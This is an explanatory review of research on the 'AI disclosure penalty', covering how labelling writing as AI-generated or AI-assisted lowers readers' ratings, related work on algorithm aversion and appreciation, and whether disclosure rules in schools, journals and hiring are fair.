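# The AI disclosure penalty: how labelling writing as AI-assisted changes its evaluation, and whether disclosure rules are fair

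## What the disclosure penalty is and how it is measured

The AI disclosure penalty is the drop in the rating of a text, or of its writer, caused by disclosing AI use when the text itself is unchanged. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a series of experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, readers rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The effect matters because schools, scholarly journals and employers increasingly ask writers to say whether they used AI, and people in the same institutions then judge the work.

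In research released in 2024, foundry10, an education research organisation in Seattle, gave 425 high school teachers and 523 teenage applicants the same introductory paragraph from a college admissions essay, according to Seattle's Child. It told some readers that the student had used ChatGPT to brainstorm ideas, refine the content and polish the final draft, others that a paid admissions coach had helped with the same tasks, and the rest that the student had worked alone. Klein reported in *1 in 3 College Applicants Used AI for Essay Help* (2024) that readers rated the student who used ChatGPT as less authentic, less ethical and less likable than the one who worked alone. Ratings of the student who had a coach fell in between.

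All the participants read the same paragraph, so the prose cannot explain the gap in ratings. GeekWire noted that they answered questions about the student who wrote it. A teacher can think well of a paragraph and still think poorly of its writer. Some experiments measure how people judge the text and others how they judge the writer, and a result for one does not carry over to the other.

### Terms

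AI-generated text is text whose wording comes mainly from an AI model. AI-assisted text is written by a person who used AI for part of the work, such as editing, translation or drafting. The foundry10 student, as described to readers, wrote AI-assisted text. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that the commercial detector GPTZero counts human-written text as "AI written" if an AI has rewritten it. Many students who drafted an essay and then had a chatbot improve it would call the result AI-assisted. STM, a trade association of scholarly publishers, makes finer distinctions in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), which lists nine classes of activity.

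In a disclosure statement, a writer says whether and how they used AI. Exposure happens when someone else discovers undisclosed AI use, perhaps by using a detector or recognising the style. Readers learn that AI played a part in both cases, but a disclosure statement also counts in favour of the writer's honesty, while exposure counts against it.

An evaluator is a person or AI model that judges a text, such as a teacher, an admissions officer, a journal reviewer or a recruiter. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems rate conference papers under different disclosure statements. Blind evaluation means judging a text without any information about how it was produced.

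### The label experiment

Most of the evidence comes from label experiments, in which everyone reads the same text but not everyone sees the same label. Researchers randomly assign each reader to one of two or more labels, for instance one naming a human author and one naming an AI model. Readers then rate the text, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The penalty is the mean rating under the human label minus the mean rating under the AI label. If those means are 5.0 and 4.4, the penalty is 0.6 points.

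Random assignment spreads readers who are harsh, hurried or averse to AI across the groups, so that with enough readers the groups differ in little besides the label. Isley and colleagues did not use random assignment. They asked admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate real essays and guess which ones AI had written. Essays that the officers thought "very likely" to come from AI received markedly lower ratings. But the officers formed their suspicions by reading the essays, and an automated scoring procedure also gave the suspect essays lower scores, though the difference was smaller. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the essays themselves. A gap remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for measured quality, which is useful evidence, but the adjustment could not account for differences they had not measured.

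The labels themselves can be very short. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, put one of two lines above a 200-word story: "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or "Author: Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". (Claude had in fact written both of the stories they used. Label experiments often involve a mild deception of this kind, which the researchers explain to participants afterwards.)

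A label can only affect readers who notice it and believe it, so careful experimenters check both. In the story experiment, 43 of 300 participants could not say afterwards which author line they had seen, and Todasco and Cesare left them out of the analysis. This is common practice, but if more readers fail the check under one label than another, the remaining groups are no longer quite random. In this experiment, 27% failed in one of the six combinations of story and label, compared with 12% across the other five. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an experiment with policy messages, reports that 92% of participants who saw a label believed it.

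The size of a penalty also depends on the comparison. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models acting as evaluators chose AI-generated passages 54.5% of the time in blind evaluation, 39.9% under a correct AI label and 65.7% under a false human label. The AI label therefore lowered the selection rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with no label and by 25.8 compared with a human label. The comparison with no label better fits a voluntary disclosure rule, since a writer who doesn't disclose submits a text without a statement. Where every writer must make a statement, the fairer comparison is with a statement that no AI was used, the baseline Leysen and colleagues chose.

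### Separating the label from the text

An experiment with a single text can measure how the label changes ratings of that text, but not how AI-generated text compares with human writing. To measure both, researchers take a human-written text and an AI-generated one and show each under both labels. The mean ratings in this table are invented.

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI | Effect of the label |
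|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| AI-generated text | 5.4 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Effect of the text (AI minus human) | +0.4 | +0.6 | |

Each row gives the scores for the same text under both labels. The AI label lowers the score of the human-written text by 0.6 points and that of the AI-generated text by 0.4, an average of 0.5. The columns compare the two texts under the same label. The AI-generated text scores higher than the human-written text by 0.4 points under the human label and 0.6 under the AI label, also an average of 0.5.

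If the researchers had used only truthful labels, they would have compared the human text labelled as human, at 5.0, with the AI text labelled as AI, also at 5.0. They would have found no difference, because the AI text's higher quality offset the penalty from its label. Something similar may have happened in the admissions data. Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. The estimate rose to 2.6 points once they accounted for the quality of the essays, because the AI-written ones were stronger on average.

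The label lowers the two texts' scores by different amounts. The 0.2-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Interactions matter for policy because the two penalties affect different people. A writer who had AI generate the text loses 0.4 points by labelling it honestly instead of falsely labelling it as human-written. If a writer who used no AI were falsely accused of using it, they would lose 0.6 points.

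Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, ran a real experiment of this shape, with research blogs and 366 readers across eleven countries. They analysed it with a regression equation, and with the invented numbers above theirs would read:

rating = 5.0 + 0.4 × (AI text) − 0.6 × (AI label) + 0.2 × (AI text and AI label)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. The −0.6 is the effect of the label on human-written text alone. The average effect is −0.5, and the two are easy to confuse in a published table. In the blog experiment, the AI label also included an assurance that the authors had reviewed the content and took full responsibility for it. The human label had no such assurance, so the two labels differed in more than whether AI was used.

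### Reading the results

*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* gives the key features of preregistration: researchers specify their design and analysis in advance, post the plan publicly before they see the outcomes, and then report every analysis they planned. This matters in research on AI disclosure because an experiment may collect ratings of creativity, quality, enjoyment and trust, and a researcher free to choose among them afterwards could report only the one that showed an effect.

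Researchers can compare results from different rating scales by expressing effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread around their mean. If the standard deviation in the invented experiment is 1.25 points, the average label effect of 0.5 points equals 0.4 standard deviations, written as *d* = 0.4. Assuming bell-shaped ratings, a random reader from the human-label group would then give a higher rating than a random reader from the AI-label group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Many articles call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these cut-offs are arbitrary and that small effects can have large consequences. For example, an effect of 0.2 may decide the outcome for an applicant at the admission threshold, even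 though it hardly matters to one far above it.

Percentages are a less safe measure because they depend on how the rating scale is numbered. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* gives the average fall in the experiments of Raj, Berg and Seamans as 6.2%. On a scale from 1 to 7, a drop from 5.00 to 4.69 would be 6.2%. If the seven steps were numbered from 0 to 6, the same drop would be nearly 8%.

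A mediator is a belief through which a label may change a rating. Raj, Berg and Seamans point to perceived authenticity, while Todasco and Cesare looked at perceived effort. A mediation analysis checks whether the label shifts the belief, and whether readers who hold the belief more strongly give different ratings. Researchers can establish that the label changes the belief because they assign the label at random. They cannot usually assign the belief, as *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains, so the link from belief to rating is still a correlation. For example, someone who enjoys a story may conclude that it must have taken a long time to write.

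In the story experiment, readers guessed a typical writing time of 148 minutes under the human label and 6 minutes under the AI label. Their ratings did not differ reliably, yet the mediation analysis estimated a negative effect of the AI label on enjoyment through perceived time. That effect may be real but masked by an opposite one, or it may come from the correlation just described. Todasco and Cesare say researchers would have to manipulate perceived effort directly to find out.

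### The policy question

Writers have long acknowledged the people who helped them, and *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes this as an established ethical and moral norm. Institutions have extended it to software. The British Columbia Medical Journal requires authors to describe any AI use in both the cover letter and the acknowledgments because, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy of the work. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, requires a section on AI use in every submission from 2027. Many American colleges have applicants certify that they have not used AI unethically, according to Fortune (2025), and some employers ask job applicants similar questions.

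The person who reads a disclosure statement may also score the work. Disclosure policies assume, as Leysen and colleagues put it, that an honest statement does not hurt an otherwise sound paper. If that assumption is false, the rule lowers the marks of the people who obey it.

To be justified, a disclosure rule has to give evaluators information relevant to what the evaluation is supposed to measure, or protect something of separate value, such as a named person's responsibility for the content. It also has to get honest answers. A writer who cares only about the rating will disclose if the penalty for disclosure is smaller than the penalty for exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers the rating by 0.4 points, exposure lowers it by 2 points, and one undisclosed user in ten is found out. Concealment then lowers the rating by only 0.2 points on average, so this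 writer would conceal, and disclosures would come mostly from scrupulous writers. The institution could improve detection, punish concealment more severely, or shrink the penalty for disclosure, for instance by withholding the statement from whoever scores the text.

A penalty is unfair when it lowers a rating for something the assessment isn't meant to measure. If an essay is meant to test unaided writing, AI help is relevant, and a lower mark may be a reasonable inference rather than a bias. But using AI to correct the grammar in a chemistry report is no reason to take points off if the report is meant to test chemistry. Even when AI use is relevant, a penalty can be unfair because it falls on people who disclose their use and misses those who don't, or because it treats equivalent help differently. The foundry10 experiment raises the last concern, since the student who had paid for an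 admissions coach was judged more favourably than the student who got help with the same tasks from a chatbot. Such coaches typically charge between $60 and $349 an hour, according to figures Klein cites. The scenario didn't tell readers what either student had learned, so defending the difference on the grounds that students learn more from a coach would rest on an assumption.

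## Algorithm aversion and how far it applies to writing

The disclosure penalty may arise because people distrust what machines produce. Well before ChatGPT, psychologists had described a similar tendency called algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. However, the experiments behind the term dealt with forecasts rather than writing, and later experiments found that people sometimes prefer the algorithm.

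### What happens when people see a model err

Statistical models have outperformed human forecasters for decades. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted health and behaviour 10% better than humans on average. They investigated why people still often choose human forecasters.

In their first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They received information about real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each one's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the paid part, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped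 the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next 10 applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just watched it beat them. They were also less confident in it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

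Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the model's advantage was much larger. Participants predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another experiment using the business school data, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain the aversion.

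Inflated expectations of machines can't explain the aversion either. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it managed 6. They expected a human to get about 17 right, and the human got 2. They overestimated both, yet it was the model that people abandoned after seeing its mistakes.

All of these participants faced an all-or-nothing choice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would choose a model more often if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict school students' scores on a maths test, and told them that the model they could use was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

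A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. The share choosing the model was 47% with no adjustment, 71% with up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5 and 68% with up to 2. A change of 2 percentiles is small compared with a typical error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was. They also made smaller errors on average when they could adjust the forecasts, because more of them used the model. In a supplementary study, people were also keener to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them, so the wish for control is not specific to machines.

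### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked a different question: do people listen less to the same advice if they think it comes from an algorithm? Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers calculated the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moved:

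weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, and are then advised that he weighs 163. If you change your guess to 149, you have moved 6 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which means you gave it a weight of 30%. Changing your guess to 152 would give it a weight of 45%. Ignoring the advice would be 0%, and adopting it fully would be 100%.

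In the actual photograph experiment, everyone received the same advice, "163 pounds". It was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute it either to people or to a simple algorithm. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 30% when they thought it came from other people and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm. Two more experiments had similar results.

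| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 26% | 38% |

This is called algorithm appreciation, and it surprised specialists. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

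When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% picked an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% picked it over their own. Seventy national security professionals, by contrast, gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. Teachers and journal reviewers are also experts, so results from the general public may not hold for them.

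Dietvorst and colleagues' results are compatible with Logg and colleagues' findings. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most people in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments also chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. Task difficulty may also matter. *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, from the Terry College of Business, describes a study in which 1,500 people evaluated photographs and relied more on algorithms as the task got harder.

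### How the task changes the preference

People also trust algorithms more for some tasks than for others. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, distinguish objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which people see as matters of opinion or intuition. They compared advertisements for human and algorithmic advisers. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

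How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. Castelo and colleagues tested how far people would rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. They told some participants that share prices depend on numerical indicators and told others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. On the researchers' measure, reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 after the numerical description and 0.22 after the emotional one. Among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.36. If the same holds for writing, the disclosure penalty could shrink as readers learn what AI can do.

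The dating advertisements seem to conflict with Logg and colleagues' dating experiment, in which people gave an algorithm more weight, but the tasks were quite different. In the experiment, participants adjusted a number that predicted a stranger's reaction, and the human advice came from an anonymous crowd. People looking at the advertisements were considering an adviser for their own love lives. They could prefer a personal adviser to a machine and still trust a machine's number over a crowd's.

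Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, found that people choosing goods preferred AI recommendations when practical qualities mattered most to them and human recommendations when pleasure did. The Darden School of Business attributes this to a widespread belief that AI is more competent than people at judging practical qualities and less competent at judging pleasurable ones. The preference for AI reversed when a practical recommendation had to match someone's unique preferences.

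Writing falls on both sides of these distinctions. People read a story for pleasure and a set of instructions for practical use. A college admissions essay has a practical purpose, but it is also supposed to express one particular person, something people think machines do badly.

### Greek teachers and the harsh grade

An AI label can also make experts too deferential. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 teachers in Greece review student work that already carried a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

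The grade was always a 5, which was wrong in both versions of the task. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair grade themselves. In one version, four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. In the other, one answer was correct and the work deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

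When the original grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The gap was therefore 0.20 points, or about 14%, larger under the AI label. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, location and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%.

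When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference, but the estimate was imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41 points, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. When both versions were analysed together, the AI label had a significantly larger effect for harsh grades, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

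The teachers deferred to the grader even though they rated it less favourably when they believed it was an algorithm. On average, they were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students at all. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

It is less clear why they deferred. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, and in their mediation analysis, higher perceived ability under the AI label accounts for much of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the work, so their answers may partly reflect the grade they had just given.

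### Does aversion to algorithms explain the penalty for texts?

The label in the Greek experiment described the grade. A disclosure statement describes the work itself, and to get from one to the other takes some argument. The case that algorithm aversion explains the disclosure penalty rests on four premises:

1. People prefer human judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does at least as well.
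2. A label can trigger this preference without any sign of a mistake.
3. People judge a text in much the same way as they decide whether to follow advice.
4. People treat an AI-assisted text as an algorithm's work.

If all four are true, a disclosure penalty should follow.

The premise that people prefer humans to algorithms holds only for some tasks. Research on subjective tasks and pleasure-related goods supports it for fiction and poetry, the kind of writing that Raj, Berg and Seamans used in their sixteen experiments. It has much less support for technical summaries or chemistry reports, where readers mostly want accurate information. Algorithm aversion therefore doesn't justify expecting the same penalty for every kind of writing.

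The 2015 experiments are evidence against this premise, because people turned away from the model after seeing its results. In a typical label experiment, by contrast, nobody points out an error.

Experience with AI does not reliably make people warier of it. Nearly half of the Greek teachers used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, yet the teachers as a group still deferred to the harsh AI grade. The effect was clearest among those who were confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact might still distrust the next text with an AI label. A direct test would show randomly chosen readers some AI errors before they rate a labelled text. If seeing errors drives the penalty, those readers should impose a larger one.

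Defining aversion more broadly is another way to keep the premise. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) includes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about who performs better. Readers who mark down a text because of its label could well fit that description. But under this definition, "algorithm aversion" is little more than a name for the penalty and doesn't explain what readers think is missing from the text.

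People often cannot check the advice they use to make a decision. Someone guessing a stranger's weight, for example, cannot tell whether a suggested 163 pounds is right, so the source of the suggestion is useful evidence. A reader rating a story can judge the story directly. An AI label may still be evidence of things the reader cannot see, such as how much effort the writer made or whether a personal account is sincere, but it adds little about how good the sentences are.

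The two kinds of experiment also differ in what counts as a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues could show that people lost money by avoiding the model, because the forecasts had true answers. A reader who rates a poem 4 instead of 5 after seeing an AI label may be biased, but this can't be proved in the same way, because a poem has no correct rating.

Ratings and reliance can even move in opposite directions. The Greek teachers showed aversion by rating the AI grader lower, but deference by correcting its harsh grade less. People who rate an AI-labelled text lower may therefore still be influenced by it. In the policy-message experiment mentioned earlier, AI labels did not make the messages less persuasive.

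**AI help as AI authorship.** Research on shared decisions gives some reason to doubt that people judge AI help as they judge AI authorship. Many more people used the forecasting model when they could adjust it, and Longoni and Cian's effect disappeared when a human and an AI recommended together. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020), the pair did as well as a human alone. By analogy, readers might not mind AI-assisted text.

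Readers might still mind AI assistance even when a person has checked the text. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the person who could adjust the forecast was also the person who relied on it, and having that control made forecasters more comfortable. With an AI-assisted text, the writer has the control and the reader sees only the result, though knowing that a person checked it may reassure some readers.

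Medicine offers a closer parallel. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research by Shaffer and colleagues in which people preferred doctors who made medical decisions without consulting an algorithm, even though the doctors who consulted one remained in charge. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) describe the same research as showing that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. The foundry10 readers likewise thought less of the student who used ChatGPT than of the one with a coach. In both cases people were judging someone for using AI, which is different from declining to follow an algorithm's advice, so the lower trust people place in AI users needs a separate explanation.

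Algorithm aversion can explain at most part of the disclosure penalty. The finding with the best support for applying to writing is that a label's effect depends on the task, which gives reason to expect a larger penalty for a poem or a personal essay than for a set of instructions. The 2015 finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes applies only if readers have had bad experiences with AI. People are also more willing to use an algorithm's forecast when they can adjust it, but this may not extend to readers. Only experiments on texts can settle whether disclosure lowers the rating of a particular kind of text.

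## The same text under an AI label or a human label

Label experiments measure source bias, a change in how people judge a message caused by its stated source rather than its content. (In research on search engines, the term refers to the ranking of machine-written text above human writing.) The AI disclosure penalty is one kind of source bias. Calling it a bias does not necessarily mean that readers are wrong to care about the source. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot wrote a love poem may have a good reason to like it less.

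### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* is the largest investigation of the effect in creative writing. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants in the United States. Each participant read a poem or a short piece of prose, written by ChatGPT in all but one experiment. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the text and others that a person had, in most cases described only as "a participant in a prior study". Participants then rated the text for creativity, quality and enjoyment in the early experiments, and for general appeal in most of the later ones.

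The human author was usually an anonymous stranger, so a writer's reputation cannot explain the average fall of 6.2%. The effect is fairly small. Based on the group averages, appeal fell by 0.20 to 0.32 standard deviations in the last three experiments.

Early results were less consistent. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), described two experiments. In one, 1,383 people read a fiction or nonfiction story about the moon landing, the Mona Lisa or the disappearance of the aviator Amelia Earhart. The AI label had no reliable effect on any rating of either kind of story. An experiment of that size would detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations about four times in five, so it should have detected a penalty as large as those found later.

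In the other experiment, 1,342 people read poems about impermanence, regret or memory. This time the AI label lowered creativity ratings by 0.18 standard deviations and quality and enjoyment ratings by 0.14. The drop came mostly from first-person poems. Raj and colleagues suggested that readers object when a machine appears to claim a human experience.

The poem experiment became the first of the sixteen published experiments. Its result depends somewhat on the analysis. The label lowered every rating when averaged over all six poems, but in a regression the coefficient for the label alone (the counterpart of the −0.6 in the invented example) was close to zero.

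The short-story experiment appears to be the pilot that Raj, Berg and Seamans left out of their average because it included non-fiction. They report a similar average with the pilot included. But the fiction in the short-story experiment showed no penalty either, so the sixteen experiments look a little more uniform than the research as a whole.

The idea that first-person writing increases the penalty found little support when 2,753 people read prose stories by a newer version of ChatGPT. The penalty appeared on all three ratings, with only weak evidence that the first person increased it for enjoyment. It showed no clear pattern across emotional tones or between poetry and prose. In one experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people. The follow-up did not find this difference, but it did find a larger penalty for stories about animals on creativity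 and quality.

### Attempts to shrink the penalty

Raj, Berg and Seamans found no feature of the text that mattered consistently, and then changed what readers knew about the AI and what they had to judge.

| What the researchers changed | Participants | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether readers judged artistry or objective quality and coherence | 3,590 | No reliable change |
| Whether readers first saw an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | 1,526 | No reliable change |
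| Whether readers got factual or humanising details about the author | 1,799 | No reliable change |
| Whether the author had a name, a gender and a picture | 864 | Larger for the humanised AI |
| The same, in two repeat experiments | 909 and 908 | No reliable change |

The experiment with articles included a control group that read about the impressive abilities of quantum computers, which would have shown whether any article about advanced technology made readers more lenient. Neither kind of AI article made a reliable difference.

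Describing the AI in human terms seemed to backfire at first, as the researchers had expected it might. But the result did not recur when they repeated the experiment with an even more human description. Two further experiments, with 423 and 1,280 people, tested whether the AI label gave readers mixed feelings. The label made the text less appealing to readers but did not give them mixed feelings.

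"We really tried at different points to 'break' it," Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Those attempts failed, which is good evidence that none of these measures removes the penalty but weaker evidence that none of them reduces it, because detecting a change in a penalty takes far more readers than detecting the penalty. An experiment with 900 readers will nearly always detect a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations but will usually miss a reduction of half.

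The experiment on artistry and coherence also does not show whether people mind AI less in practical writing, a question from research on algorithm aversion. Even the readers who checked for coherence were reading a story, so researchers would still have to compare stories with texts such as instructions or technical summaries.

### When a person used AI to write

Longoni and Cian's research on recommendations suggested that readers might accept AI as a human writer's helper. Raj, Berg and Seamans tested this in their final three experiments by telling some readers that a person had written the text using AI. The table shows the average appeal under each label.

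| Text and number of readers | Human alone | Human using AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT stories, 856 readers | 5.80 | 5.43 | 5.39 |
| ChatGPT stories, 665 readers | 5.76 | 5.32 | 5.44 |
| Prize-winning human stories, 1,572 readers | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.58 |

In the first of these experiments, a fourth group read that the author was an AI tool that people use, and rated the stories 5.28. None of the three experiments found reliably higher ratings for writing credited to a human who used AI than for writing credited to an AI alone.

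The prize-winning stories came from the *Writer's Digest* short story competitions of 2018 to 2022, so their writers had presumably worked without AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans used them to test whether the penalty depended on weak AI prose, and found that it did not. After they adjusted for which of the five stories each person had read, the AI label lowered appeal by 0.393 points and the label for a human using AI lowered it by 0.390. A writer wrongly suspected of using AI for help could therefore lose about as much appeal as one whose work readers believe is AI-generated. The choice of story mattered much more than the label, as the most popular story scored about 2.6 points higher than the least popular.

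The penalty for AI assistance also appears outside fiction. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for messages that a person wrote with AI's help.

Readers can't tell from a phrase like "using an AI model" how much the AI did. Some may picture a writer correcting commas, and others a writer pasting in a finished story. In University of Zurich experiments reported by The Decoder, nearly 2,000 people judged news headlines. They found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less credible, even when a human had written them, and tended to assume that AI had produced the whole article. When readers know how much AI helped, the amount affects their ratings. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that ratings fall especially when AI has generated new content.

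### Authenticity as an explanation

Raj, Berg and Seamans think readers penalise AI writing mainly because it seems less authentic. They measured perceived authenticity in eight of the experiments, and the AI label lowered it every time. In most cases, the label had no reliable effect of its own once they accounted for authenticity. They also tested whether readers penalised AI writing because they felt AI threatened their identity, and found that this did not explain the penalty.

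The experiment with prize-winning stories shows how the calculation works. The AI label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.473 points. Among people who had read the same story under the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with another 0.681 points of appeal. Multiplying the two gives the part of the penalty that runs through authenticity:

total effect (−0.393) = −0.473 × 0.681 (through authenticity) − 0.071 (everything else)

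The first part comes to −0.322, or 82% of the total. The remaining −0.071 is too small to distinguish from zero.

But the same calculation works almost as well for other beliefs. How much readers liked the author accounts for 80% of the penalty. Beliefs about the author's emotional abilities account for 154%, which would mean that readers preferred writing labelled as AI once those beliefs were accounted for. More likely, enjoying a story leads readers to rate its author's emotional abilities more highly, just as it may lead them to overestimate the writing time. Enjoyment could raise their ratings of authenticity in the same way.

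Readers rated the author's emotional ability 0.727 points lower for a human using AI than for a human alone, and 1.044 points lower for an AI alone. If lower perceived emotional ability drove the penalty, the text should have lost less appeal when labelled as the work of a human using AI than when labelled as the work of an AI, but it lost almost the same amount under both labels. Perceived authenticity fits this result better, since it fell by 0.557 points for the human using AI and 0.473 for the AI. The experiment with 665 readers shows a similar pattern.

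This favours authenticity over emotional ability as the explanation, but doesn't prove it. To do that, researchers would have to vary how authentic a text seems while keeping the AI label the same. For example, they might tell some readers of an AI-assisted memoir that the events happened to the writer, and others that the writer made them up.

### News and public information

For factual writing, the best evidence on a general population comes from Britain. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults an article styled like a BBC News report about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For half of the readers, the article ended with an AI icon and a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The participants came from a random sample of British addresses, which makes them more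 representative than volunteers on a research website.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Concern about misinformation in online news and support for the policy hardly changed. The result for policy support agrees with the policy-message experiment in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, although older people in that experiment reacted more negatively to the AI label, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*.

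Wang and colleagues also gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The label's penalty in accuracy ratings was smaller in this group, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make the penalty worse by drawing attention to the label. Their estimates imply that the label lowered the article's accuracy rating by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and by about 0.08 among those who had.

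Raj, Berg and Seamans found no such improvement with their articles about AI. Their participants may have already known more about it. In Britain in mid-2024, 53% of Wang and colleagues' respondents had heard at most a small amount about generative AI, or weren't sure. Readers may also worry about different things in the two kinds of text. Facts about the technology may reassure someone who doubts a news report, but they don't make a poem more personal.

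A label can also affect how much readers remember. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people, readers told at the start that AI had produced a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information.

### Favouring humans or disliking AI

An experiment that compares a human label with an AI label cannot tell whether readers reward the human or punish the machine. Adding a group that sees no label splits the penalty into two parts:

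human label − AI label = (human label − no label) + (no label − AI label)

The first bracket is a bonus for human authorship and the second is a deduction for AI.

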